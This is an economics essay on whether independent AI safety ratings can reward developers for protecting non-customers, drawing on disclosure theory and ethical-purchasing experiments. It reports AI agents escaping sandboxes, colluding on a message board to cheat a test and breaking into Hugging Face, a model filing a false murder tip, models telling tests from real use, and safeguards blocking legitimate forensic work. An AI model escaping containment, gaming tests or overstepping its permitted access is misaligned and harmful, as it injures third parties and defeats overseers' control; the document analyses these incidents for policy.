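# Can independent ratings make it pay for AI developers to protect people who are not their customers?

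## Harm to people who are not customers, and what a rating can do about it

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to models that write text and software, produce images and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks by themselves. Many of the effects of these sales fall on the buyers, but some fall on other people. For example, a fraudster may use a chatbot to write to a pensioner who has never been a customer of the company that built it, and the pensioner's loss does not appear in that company's accounts. Economics can help answer whether published safety ratings could give developers a commercial reason to prevent such losses, and so can the history of product testing, which is much longer than that of AI ratings.

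A *non-customer* is someone who neither bought nor uses a product but can be harmed by it. The model case is a pedestrian hit by a car that someone else chose and paid for. Economists call the pedestrian's injury an *externality*, meaning a harm or benefit of a sale that falls on someone outside the sale and is not included in the price.

An *independent rating* is a published comparison of products or firms by a body that neither makes nor sells them. *Certification* is a pass given to products or firms that meet a standard. Two firms with the same certificate look alike to a buyer even if one far exceeds the standard, whereas a graded comparison gives the better firm something to advertise. Raters often combine the results of several tests into a single grade or star count, called the *headline rating*, which buyers see and sellers advertise. Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests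 new cars, counts pedestrian protection toward its stars, so it is the obvious precedent for an AI rating that covers people who are not customers.

### Who bears the harm

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, groups the risks of general-purpose AI by cause: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Grouping them by victim is more useful for studying ratings, because a buyer's willingness to pay for safety is likely to depend on whose safety it is.

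Some harm falls on users. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that at least eight states had sued over the chatbot by November. The states allege, among other things, that it gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

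Other harm falls on the business that pays for the model. A firm may let a model answer its clients or edit its records, and the firm loses money when the answers are wrong or the records disappear. Often the employer pays and an employee uses the model, but both are on the customer's side and can complain to the seller or push for a change of supplier.

People who are not customers have no such influence over the seller. Bengio and colleagues list scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery among the present misuses of AI. They say these harms are well documented, but systematic data on their prevalence and severity remain scarce, which makes it hard for a rater to decide how much weight each harm deserves. Non-customers harmed by misuse also include the victims of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and would include the victims of a biological or chemical weapon built with a model's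 help. In all these cases the customer may well be the wrongdoer. *Safeguards*, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as trained refusals and filters, then make the product worse for the person paying for it.

Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's effective command, could harm the public. Customers have some stake in preventing it because they are part of the public. But they are no more exposed than non-customers, and cancelling a subscription does not protect them.

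These groups overlap in practice. The states suing over ChatGPT also allege that it has coached people to hurt or kill others. If so, one conversation could have harmed both a user and a stranger.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which researchers and companies share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the test with AI agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps, and kept them in sandboxes, sealed environments that should have had no internet access. The agents escaped, and according to OpenAI's account, reported by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, they inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test and broke in with the help of stolen credentials. They had been told to hack, but nobody had told them to attack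 another company.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, investigated the incident. They found that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026).

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose model had attacked it. The intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in how Hugging Face processes uploads to run code on one of its machines. From there the agents gained deeper access, collected credentials, spread into several internal clusters over a weekend, and reached a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it still had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials,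 bring in outside forensic specialists, and work through a log of more than 17,000 events. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, which made a little work for people with even less connection to OpenAI.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

There was no customer in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI was testing its own models for its own purposes. Any benefit went to OpenAI and, indirectly, to future buyers of its products. The harm fell on Hugging Face and, to a small extent, on its users.

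The same firm can be a non-customer in relation to one harm and a customer in relation to another. To analyse the attack, Hugging Face first turned to leading models that other companies sell over the internet. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator who submits attack code from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Within days, a model had harmed the company as a non-customer and safeguards had obstructed it as a customer. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

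On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, making it a public nuisance under state law. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, NPR). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI officials told the state the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then declined to provide full information about the incidents (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

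Bonta also alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. If so, an examiner who tested only the released product would have found the safeguards in place and learned nothing about the danger to Hugging Face.

The California Attorney General's Office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), comes close to a textbook description of an externality when it states that the public should not have to "bear the cost" of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. Attorney General Bonta is trying to move that cost back to the company. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits from the risky ones, restore money that people and organisations lost, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The penalties alone might be trivial. They would come to $200,000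 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, although it could count quite differently. The claim on profits could be worth far more.

These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the picture they give. Its spokesperson said the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical report and the independent report OpenAI has published since the incident. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gives some support to the first point. It reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

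### The false murder tip in Philadelphia

The other case is much smaller. The Philadelphia police run a website, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can leave tips about open homicide cases. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 generate example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them. One of the pages was on the police site. According to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder, although it had none.

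The police first learned of the event when Anthropic informed them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). They searched the site's records and found the tip marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators. In a statement, the department reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and asked them to take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

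Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups such behaviour into four kinds. One is submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and another is working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. The company judged the real-world impact of these cases to be minimal and said it was changing its training to make them less likely. That judgement seems fair for the Philadelphia tip, since a spam filter happened to catch it. A more plausible tip might have taken up detectives' time or raised a family's hopes.

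Anthropic ran this exercise for itself, so here too there was no customer. The people at risk were the police, the investigators and the relatives of a murder victim. A customer who gets a bad result usually notices and can cancel. The police heard of the event only because Anthropic told them, and until then they could not complain. Hugging Face noticed its attacker but at first could not tell whose it was. When victims cannot trace a harm to a developer, the developer is unlikely to lose sales over it unless somebody investigates and publishes the findings.

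### Hidden quality and externality

A market might supply too little safety because buyers cannot see how safe a product is, or because they do not bear the harm it causes. Ratings deal with these two problems very differently.

There is good reason to think that AI has a problem of *hidden quality*, meaning that buyers cannot see how safe a product is. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry, including safety practices and pre-deployment testing. They argue that more transparency would help consumers and the public make decisions, and that third parties should check developers' claims. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager might pay extra for a safe one, but cannot tell which one is safe. An accurate rating can solve this problem if the parent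 sees and trusts it.

An externality is harder for a rating to fix than buyers' ignorance. Suppose that a safeguard adds $1 a month to the cost of a subscription and spares the subscriber $5 of expected harm. A subscriber who knows this will pay for it, so the only obstacle is ignorance, which a rating removes. Now suppose that the same safeguard spares strangers the $5 and does nothing for the subscriber. It is worth just as much to society, but a subscriber who cares only about personal benefit will still choose a rival product that is $1 cheaper, even after reading the rating. The rating could even hurt the safer developer. If safeguards sometimes block legitimate work, as they did at Hugging Face, a buyer may take a high mark for protecting strangers as a warning about refusals.

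So a competitive market, left to itself, will tend to protect non-customers less than the harm to them would justify. Developers do take some precautions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards, because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks that year for managing the risks of their most capable models. But most such risk management is still voluntary, and a company may drop a voluntary measure that costs money and brings none in if a rival does without it.

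A rating of externalities can still be useful. Some buyers care about strangers, and others may fear a lawsuit or a scandal if a model they deploy injures someone. A rater can also count the protection of non-customers toward the headline rating, so that a buyer who wants the top grade for selfish reasons also pays to protect other people. Only evidence can show whether any of these motives would lead buyers to pay enough to cover the cost of the safeguards.

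Ratings also depend on what a rater can find out. Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. If a rater relies on such tests, a model's quality may stay hidden from the rater as well as the buyer.

### Who buys AI, and the test for a rating

A rating influences developers mainly through their customers, who are a mixed group. Individuals are the most numerous. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading systems at 700 million or more in early 2026, but many of them pay nothing and so can't threaten to take their money elsewhere. Firms buy AI for their staff and have purchasing departments that can read a long assessment. Governments are unusual customers because the non-customers a model might harm include their own citizens. App developers pay to build a model into their own products.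 Users of those products may not know which model is inside, and a rating of the model affects them only if the app developer takes it into account.

These buyers have different reasons to care about non-customers, and a rating that doesn't influence individuals might still influence a government ministry or a bank. Suppose two developers are alike except that one protects non-customers and bears the full cost of doing so, including the engineering, the delayed releases and the customers who leave because a model refused their requests. Once an independent rating has made this difference public, does the developer that protects non-customers make at least as much profit across all these buyers as the other?

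## Economic theory of when protecting non-customers pays

Whether a developer that protects non-customers can match its rival's profit depends partly on how buyers use information about quality. Economists usually start from Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Both papers show that when buyers can verify a seller's claims, good sellers reveal their quality even when no law requires it, and buyers take silence as a bad sign.

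### Why good sellers reveal their quality

Grossman's example is a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box has room for 100 apples but cannot look inside. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may say nothing, or something vague such as "at least three". If the seller says nothing, a buyer can infer that the box is empty, because a seller with any apples would have said so and charged more. In the same way, "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even if the seller is a monopolist and the buyer will never return.

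With several sellers, the best one discloses first. Suppose five AI developers sell models that differ in how often they invent facts, and a monthly subscription is worth $10, $20, $30, $40 or $50 to a buyer who knows which model it is. (All dollar figures in this section are hypothetical.) If no developer publishes its results, buyers pay the average, $30. The best developer therefore publishes and charges $50. The average among the other four is now $25, so the developer whose model is worth $40 publishes too. This continues until only the worst developer is silent, and buyers can infer that its model is worth $10. Economists call this *unravelling*.

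Milgrom models a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can hide any of them but cannot misreport them. If the buyer responds sensibly to every report, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. But when the buyer can absorb only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better. A busy person choosing a chatbot is in much the same position, which is one reason to have a rater, rather than the seller, choose the headline facts.

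Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind unravelling, and many markets violate at least one. If publishing results costs money, only sellers above some level of quality will do it. Buyers may also not notice when a seller discloses nothing. Restaurants, for example, have usually not shown their hygiene reports until regulators compelled them. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that even when disclosure is free, a firm may withhold information about its quality, whether high or low, if products have several attributes and buyers want different things. Dranove and Jin explain that better-informed buyers can make price competition fiercer, which hurts good and bad firms alike.

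A rater that tests every product and publishes the results can overcome most of these obstacles, but the argument still depends on buyers being willing to pay something for any improvement in quality.

### Why the argument fails for harm to strangers

Grossman ranks qualities by the price a buyer would pay for each, and sets aside the case in which two of them fetch the same price. The buyer is then indifferent between them, "so it does not matter to him which is the truth". Leaving this case out matters little for a seller of apples, but the case can include harm to strangers, because a buyer may pay the same for a product whether or not it harms other people.

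Suppose that the five developers now differ only in how reliably their models refuse to help fraudsters, and that buyers care only about themselves. Every subscription is then worth $30 to them. The developer with the best safeguards could pay for an outside test and publish the results, but it still couldn't charge more than $30, so it doesn't publish. Not publishing is therefore no longer a bad sign, so the next best developer has no reason to publish either, and the process that exposed the worst model in the earlier example never starts.

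An independent rater would not change this by publishing all five results. As with the $1 safeguard in the earlier example, buyers would know which model protects strangers best but still would not pay more for it.

Milgrom's theorem still holds in this example, but it doesn't help the victims. He defines full disclosure as concealing nothing relevant to the buyer's decision, so if the buyer ignores harm to strangers, a developer can hide all of that harm and still meet the definition.

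If buyers associate strong safeguards with refusals, unravelling could instead favour the developer that protects non-customers least. That developer would have a reason to advertise how seldom its model refuses, and buyers may suspect that developers who don't advertise this are strict.

Warranties, Grossman's other remedy for hidden quality, have the same limit. Buyers often cannot judge how well a car is built, but anyone can see when it breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdown. A full warranty compensates the buyer for the whole loss, whatever the car's quality, but it pays nothing to pedestrians or fraud victims, who have no contract with the seller. They must rely on liability law, if it covers them.

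### The lemons argument for certifying AI

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, Digital Trust Council, July 2026) argues that hidden quality is a main reason the market fails to reward trustworthy AI. The argument draws on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", named after bad used cars that look like good ones. Buyers cannot tell a developer that pays for safety teams and tests from one that only uses the same marketing language, so they discount everyone's claims, and the careful developer cannot charge more for its care.

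Papakonstantinou and colleagues give a reason why unravelling may not solve this problem as it should. A developer that documents its model's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors material to use against it, while a rival that says little avoids this. The researchers propose independent certification based on what happens when people use a system in the real world. It would have several tiers, making it closer to a graded rating than to a simple pass.

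Suppose a careful developer's model is worth $30 a month to a buyer and costs $27 to supply, while a careless developer's is worth $20 and costs $18. If buyers cannot tell the models apart and think each equally likely, they will pay $25. The careful developer loses $2 on every sale and leaves. A reliable certificate lets it charge up to $30 and stay in the market.

Now suppose the $10 difference between the models is harm to strangers. Each model is then worth $20 to a buyer who cares only about personal benefit, so the careful developer cannot cover its $27 cost, with or without the certificate. The lemons argument applies to externalities only to the extent that buyers already care about them and lack the information to act on that concern.

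Papakonstantinou and colleagues do not make this distinction. They define trustworthy AI by its results for the people it affects, which would include non-customers, but the market they describe pays only for what buyers, investors and regulators want. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture capitalists that they cite, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, because they avoid costly incidents and earn customers' trust. Only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. A rating could help such investors, but both of their reasons concern the company's own success, so those reasons apply to harm to non-customers only when it is expensive for the company or drives customers away.

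The paper concedes that certification may change nothing "if buyers do not care enough". It proposes that large organisations use the certificate in their decisions, for example in purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' checks. It cites as a precedent SOC 2, an auditing standard for how securely a service company handles customer data. Large corporate buyers began to demand SOC 2 reports from suppliers, and the standard spread without a law requiring it.

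SOC 2 is good evidence that large buyers can make a voluntary standard almost compulsory. It is weaker evidence that they would do so to protect other people, because the buyers who required it were protecting data whose loss would have hurt them. A bank has much more reason to ask whether its AI supplier will leak its records than whether the supplier's model helps criminals defraud another bank's clients.

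### Four ways a rating can still raise profit

A rating of externalities can raise a developer's profit if someone who influences its income or decisions responds to the rating. This could happen in four ways.

Some buyers will pay to avoid contributing to other people's harm. Kotchen (2006), in *Green Markets and Private Provision of Public Goods*, models products that combine a private benefit with a public one, such as organic food that feeds the buyer and spares a river some pollution. Kotchen finds that under reasonable conditions these products can either improve or worsen environmental quality and social welfare. They can make things worse because a concerned buyer could instead buy the ordinary product and donate to an environmental cause. Someone who switches to the green product may stop donating, and the lost donation may have done more good than the purchase does.

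*Impure Public Goods and the Comparative Statics of Environmentally Friendly Consumption* (2003) likewise includes both the ordinary product and the direct donation among the buyer's choices. This suggests a limit on how much extra even a generous buyer will pay for a safer product. If giving $3 to charity protects strangers as well as the safer product does, a buyer who only wants to protect them has no reason to pay $5 extra for it. The limit is probably high for AI, since few people could match the protection of a developer's safeguards by donating.

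Kotchen's model also fits AI imperfectly because choosing a safer chatbot does little direct good. Each purchase of organic food replaces some ordinary farming, but an honest subscriber who moves to a chatbot with strong safeguards prevents little harm directly, because they were never going to defraud anyone. The move helps strangers mostly through the effect of lost sales on developers, and one lost subscription has very little effect. Concerned buyers may therefore feel that their choice is futile, unless they value taking part for its own sake.

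A rater can also reach buyers who don't care about strangers, by requiring protection of non-customers for a grade that buyers want for their own reasons. A parent may want the chatbot with the best headline rating because it seems safest for a child. If the top grade also requires strong safeguards against fraud, the parent's subscription helps pay for those safeguards, even if the parent doesn't know the grade requires them.

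A headline rating that omits non-customers could leave them worse off than no rating. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which firms that must disclose one dimension of quality invest in it and cut back on others. An AI rating that covered only accuracy and privacy might similarly draw engineers away from work on misuse. This is an argument for including non-customers in any rating that becomes influential, even if few buyers ask for it.

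Large buyers, insurers and lawmakers can attach money or legal consequences to a rating. A government might buy only from developers above a certain grade, an insurer might charge those developers lower premiums, and a legislature might give the grade some legal effect. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report an early step towards this, a Connecticut law signed in June 2026 that creates a pilot programme for independent organisations to check AI systems against objectives the state defines. A state has reason to include harm to non-customers in these objectives because they also vote and pay taxes there.

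Finally, a rating can influence a developer through its engineers, investors and managers. Engineers may prefer to work for a developer with a good grade, which makes hiring cheaper. Investors may worry that a poor grade will be followed by lawsuits. Managers may dislike being publicly ranked below a competitor. These motives could matter even if no customer reads the rating, but they are the hardest to value in money, and a manager under financial pressure may ignore them.

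### The profit condition

The first two routes, through concerned buyers and through the headline grade, fit into a simple condition. Take two developers of equal size, only one of which protects non-customers, and let:

- *N* be the number of buyers each developer starts with;
- *m* be the yearly profit margin on one buyer;
- *C* be the yearly cost of protecting non-customers, including customers who leave because of refusals;
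- *s* be the share of the rival's buyers who switch to the protective developer out of concern for others;
- *b* be the share who would not switch for that reason but do switch for a better headline grade.

If the rater publishes protection of non-customers as a *separate score*, beside the headline rating and with no effect on it, only the concerned buyers respond. Protection pays if

*sNm* ≥ *C*.

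If the rater combines it with the rest of the assessment in the headline rating, both groups respond, and protection pays if

(*s* + *b*)*Nm* ≥ *C*.

Suppose that each developer has 1 million buyers and earns a margin of $50 a year on each. Protection costs $4 million a year. Engineering and delayed releases account for $2.5 million, and the other $1.5 million is the margin lost on the 30,000 customers (3%) who leave because the model refuses too many requests. Suppose also that 2% of the rival's buyers switch out of concern for others and another 10% switch because of the headline grade.

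| Invented example, per year | Separate score | Combined headline rating |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rival's buyers who switch | 2% | 12% |
| Buyers gained | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| Margin gained | $1 million | $6 million |
| Cost of protection | $4 million | $4 million |
| Change in profit | −$3 million | +$2 million |

The break-even share is *C* divided by *Nm*, or 8% here. The same safeguards lose money under one rating design but make money under the other, with no change in anyone's altruism. Estimating the two shares in real markets requires experiments and sales data.

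Size helps a developer only with costs that do not grow with its customer base. Engineering may cost about the same for 1 million customers as for 100 million, but the number who leave over refusals will probably grow in proportion. Under the separate score, the developer in the example gains buyers equal to 2% of its customer base and loses 3% of its existing customers, so it would lose money at any size.

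The combined rating works only if protecting non-customers affects whether a developer gets the grade. Suppose that the top grade requires 80 points out of 100 and that protecting non-customers is worth 10. A developer can ignore them and still score 90, so it can win the buyers who want the top grade without paying for protection, and *b* is in effect zero. A *minimum-score rule* prevents this by withholding the grade unless each part of the assessment reaches a set minimum. The condition also assumes that a better score means better protection. If a developer can raise its score cheaply by gaming the test, it will earn the extra margin while non-customers gain little.

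The other two routes add a term, *E*, which is the yearly value to the developer of everything else that depends on protecting non-customers, including government contracts, lower insurance premiums, avoided fines and easier hiring. A separate score then pays if *sNm* + *E* ≥ *C*. In the example, *E* would have to be at least $3 million, which one large public contract might provide. A separate score can therefore pay even if consumers ignore it, provided a few powerful organisations use it.

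### When every rival has the top grade

The $2 million gain gives the rival a reason to imitate the developer. Once the rival also has the top grade, buyers have no reason to switch, and the 120,000 who switched go back. The customers who dislike refusals no longer have a more permissive product to move to, so they stay, and the cost of protection falls to $2.5 million. The next table gives one developer's change in yearly profit under the combined rating, compared with a market in which neither developer protects non-customers.

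| Invented example, per year | Rival does not protect | Rival protects |
|---|---|---|
| Developer protects | +$2 million | −$2.5 million |
| Developer does not protect | 0 | −$4.5 million |

When both developers protect non-customers, neither gains an advantage over the other, and each earns $2.5 million less than it did before the rating existed. Neither will stop, though, because a developer that did would save $2.5 million and gain $1.5 million from its rival's frustrated customers, but lose $6 million from buyers who want the top grade.

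This result is good for strangers but bad for developers, who can recover some of the cost only by raising prices. Developers therefore share an interest in opposing the rating or weakening its standard. The result also depends on buyers punishing a developer for losing a grade as strongly as they rewarded it for gaining one, which they may not do if they have stopped paying attention.

van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in *Green Clubs*, analyse a similar tension among firms that voluntarily agree to meet an environmental standard. Membership gives a firm a reputation that outsiders lack, but clubs can become congested, meaning that each new member reduces what membership is worth to the others. A rater can restore the advantage of being ahead by raising the standard for the top grade, at the price of a new round of costs.

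### A model of safety investment in the AI supply chain

The buyers discussed so far choose a product for themselves, but much AI reaches the public through companies that build someone else's model into their own services. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this arrangement. In its setup, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The language model lowers the firms' costs but sometimes causes accidents, for instance by giving a traveller unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking.

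The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee for using its model. The firms then decide how much safety training to add. Finally, they choose how much to produce, and prices adjust until buyers take it all, a standard set-up called Cournot competition. Only the firms bear the losses from accidents, through damaged reputations or penalties. The provider cares about safety because firms will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

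Tsoy measures investment by the amount of data used for safety training. In simplified form, a firm's cost per unit of output is

base cost + penalty ÷ (safety data)^β,

where β is a positive number that describes how quickly accidents fall as data grows. If β is one half, four times as much data halves the cost of accidents. The provider's data helps every firm but suits each of them less well than the firm's own. When the provider invests more, the firms invest less, but never by so much that the total falls.

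Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. However, as the number of firms grows, each earns less and has less reason to invest, while the provider has more reason to invest because it can sell the improvement to more firms. Total investment can therefore fall as the first few competitors are added and rise once there are many.

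The provider may still invest too little in safety because it negotiates with each firm separately and so captures only part of the value its safety work creates. The firms might all gain by jointly paying for a safer model, but nobody bargains for the group.

In Tsoy's model, legal minimum standards do not reduce total safety investment, whether they apply to the provider or to the firms. But strict standards reduce profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Higher fines for accidents increase safety investment but reduce profits, while subsidies increase both at public expense. Moving an existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on. These results assume that enforcement is perfect and that access to AI does not let one firm drive its competitors out of business. The second assumption may not hold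 in industries that AI is changing quickly.

Very little of this safety may reach non-customers. Tsoy lists refusing to help with misconduct as a property that training can improve, but when the firms calculate profit, they count only what an accident costs them. The main measure of welfare omits direct harm even to consumers. An appendix adds that harm, but the model has no term for non-customers, and the analysis excludes catastrophic risks.

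Another extension in the paper allows for several kinds of safety, each with its own penalty and training data. Under the formulas, a kind with no penalty gets no investment beyond the model's baseline. A travel agency and its supplier would pay to prevent bad legal advice, but that spending would not stop the model from helping a fraudster whose victims cost neither company anything.

The firms in Tsoy's model already know how safe the provider's model is, so hidden quality cannot explain this gap, and a rating that only repeated this information would change nothing. A rating could increase their investment in protecting strangers if it made harm to strangers more expensive for them, for example by turning an obscure incident into a scandal or giving a regulator grounds for a fine.

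## Experiments and purchases: do buyers pay to protect strangers?

If a rater publishes a separate score for protecting non-customers, how much a developer gains from protecting them depends mainly on what share of its rival's buyers would switch out of concern for strangers. That share can't be worked out from theory, and the most useful evidence comes from laboratory games and from purchases of supermarket coffee and cars, all of which differ from AI subscriptions in important ways.

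### A market with a third person in it

In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), Bartling, Weber and Yao created a small product market in a Swiss laboratory. Sellers could make a good cheaply and harm someone outside the trade, or spend more to reduce the harm. If buyers had cared only about their own earnings, they would have bought the cheap version, and sellers would have had no reason to offer the less harmful one.

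Instead, many buyers and sellers kept choosing the less harmful version, and buyers paid more for it. The pattern generally persisted when the researchers changed features of the market. So it is too pessimistic, for at least some people, to assume that buyers value every subscription equally no matter how much it harms strangers.

FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, published by Bartling and others in 2019. The original and replication teams overlap, so this is weaker support than an independent replication. The 2019 study also found that it made only a slight difference whether the harm fell heavily on a few people or lightly on many. That is encouraging for AI ratings, since a safeguard against fraud slightly lowers the risk to each of very many people.

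In a related laboratory market, Bartling, Valero and Weber varied buyers' incomes and found that richer buyers made a larger share of socially responsible purchases. Concern for strangers may therefore be weakest among people who use free chatbots or look for the cheapest subscription.

These experiments are good evidence that buyers' concern for strangers exists and can survive in a market. They are a poor guide to how strong that concern is elsewhere, because participants know that researchers are studying them and the sums are small. Buying the cheap good in the laboratory also directly harms somebody, unlike an honest person's chatbot subscription.

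### Choosing not to know

A rating can influence concerned buyers only if they look at it. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people want to know how their choices affect someone else. Each participant chose between option A, which paid the participant $6, and option B, which paid $5. The choice also determined what a second person received, in one of two ways:

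| Payment to chooser / other person | If their interests conflict | If their interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| Option B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

In the first case, taking A gives the chooser $1 more and the other person $4 less. In the second, A is better for both. Participants did not know which case applied, but could find out for free by clicking a button.

Anyone who wanted to treat the other person well had a reason to click, but 44% of participants chose without clicking. Participants were also less generous than a comparison group that could see all the payments. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. If they can avoid learning that they are hurting someone, they can take the extra dollar and still think well of themselves.

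Other researchers have reproduced the result many times. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it in a double-blind experiment, designed to keep participants from worrying about what the experimenter thought of them. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combined 14 studies that used the game and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) stayed ignorant, though the rate varied from 16% to 73% between studies. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues), a broader meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions, found that 40% of participants avoided the information. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

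How often people avoid information varies widely, which matters to anyone designing a rating. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which ignorance was most common when participants had to act to see the payments, less common when they had to actively choose whether to look, and least common when the payments appeared unless they declined. People also avoid information less when being fair costs them less. Other effects are harder to explain. Putting the decision to look and the decision about money on separate screens greatly reduced ignorance in one study and made almost no difference in another. Some experiments, including one in Norway, did not find the effect that Dana and colleagues reported.

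Some participants may not have been paying attention, but inattentive buyers would also leave a score unread. A separate score on a rater's website is much like the hidden payments, because buyers must look for it and may prefer not to. If the rater prints the score next to the price, buyers will find it harder to avoid. A combined headline rating doesn't have this problem, because buyers don't need to know what it covers.

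Participants in the game had little to do except decide, and they could get the information with one click. Someone choosing a chatbot has to find the rater, trust it and understand the score. The share of real buyers who never see a separate score is therefore probably well above 45%.

### Fair Trade coffee in 26 stores

Ethical shopping looks much more common in surveys than in sales. More than 75% of US coffee buyers in a 2006 survey said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee, which guarantees growers in developing countries a minimum price. More than half said they would pay an extra dollar. A few years later, Fair Trade coffee made up only slightly over 3% of US retail coffee sales.

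Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, who bring these figures together in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (2015), suspect that survey answers partly reflect a wish to look good. To see how people spend their own money, they ran two experiments in 26 stores of a large US grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. They used the chain's two best-selling Fair Trade coffees, a French roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99, which customers scooped from bins.

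The first experiment tested the label alone. The researchers removed other mentions of Fair Trade from the coffee bins. For four weeks, half the stores put a Fair Trade label on the bins, and the other half used a label of the same size and colour with only the brand name. The two groups then swapped labels for another four weeks. The coffee and its price did not change, so any consistent difference in sales had to come from the label's content.

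Together, the two coffees sold about 10% more with the Fair Trade label. Sales of the French roast rose about 8% and sales of the blend about 13%. Sales of an unlabelled extra-dark French roast, probably the closest substitute, fell about 9%, which suggests that some shoppers switched to the labelled coffees.

In the second experiment, the researchers raised the price of both coffees by $1 in some stores and put up a sign linking the higher price to Fair Trade. The two coffees responded very differently:

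| | French roast | Cheaper blend |
|---|---|---|
| Price increase | 8% | 9% |
| Change in sales | 2% higher | More than 30% lower |
| Other coffee that gained buyers | None clearly | Colombian, still at $10.99 |

The result for the French roast is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval running from a 13% fall in sales to an 18% rise. But even a 13% fall would be small compared with how buyers had reacted to earlier price changes. In the chain's past sales records, a 1% change in the price of one of these coffees typically moved its sales by about 4% in the opposite direction, so an 8% increase might have reduced French roast sales by around a third. The Fair Trade message seems to have kept most of the buyers who would otherwise have left. Buyers of the blend reacted to the price about as strongly as they had without any such message.

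Hainmueller and colleagues' experiments are the strongest evidence here that an ethical label can change real purchases, but they cannot show why. Some shoppers may have cared about the growers, while others may have wanted to feel good or assumed that Fair Trade coffee tasted better.

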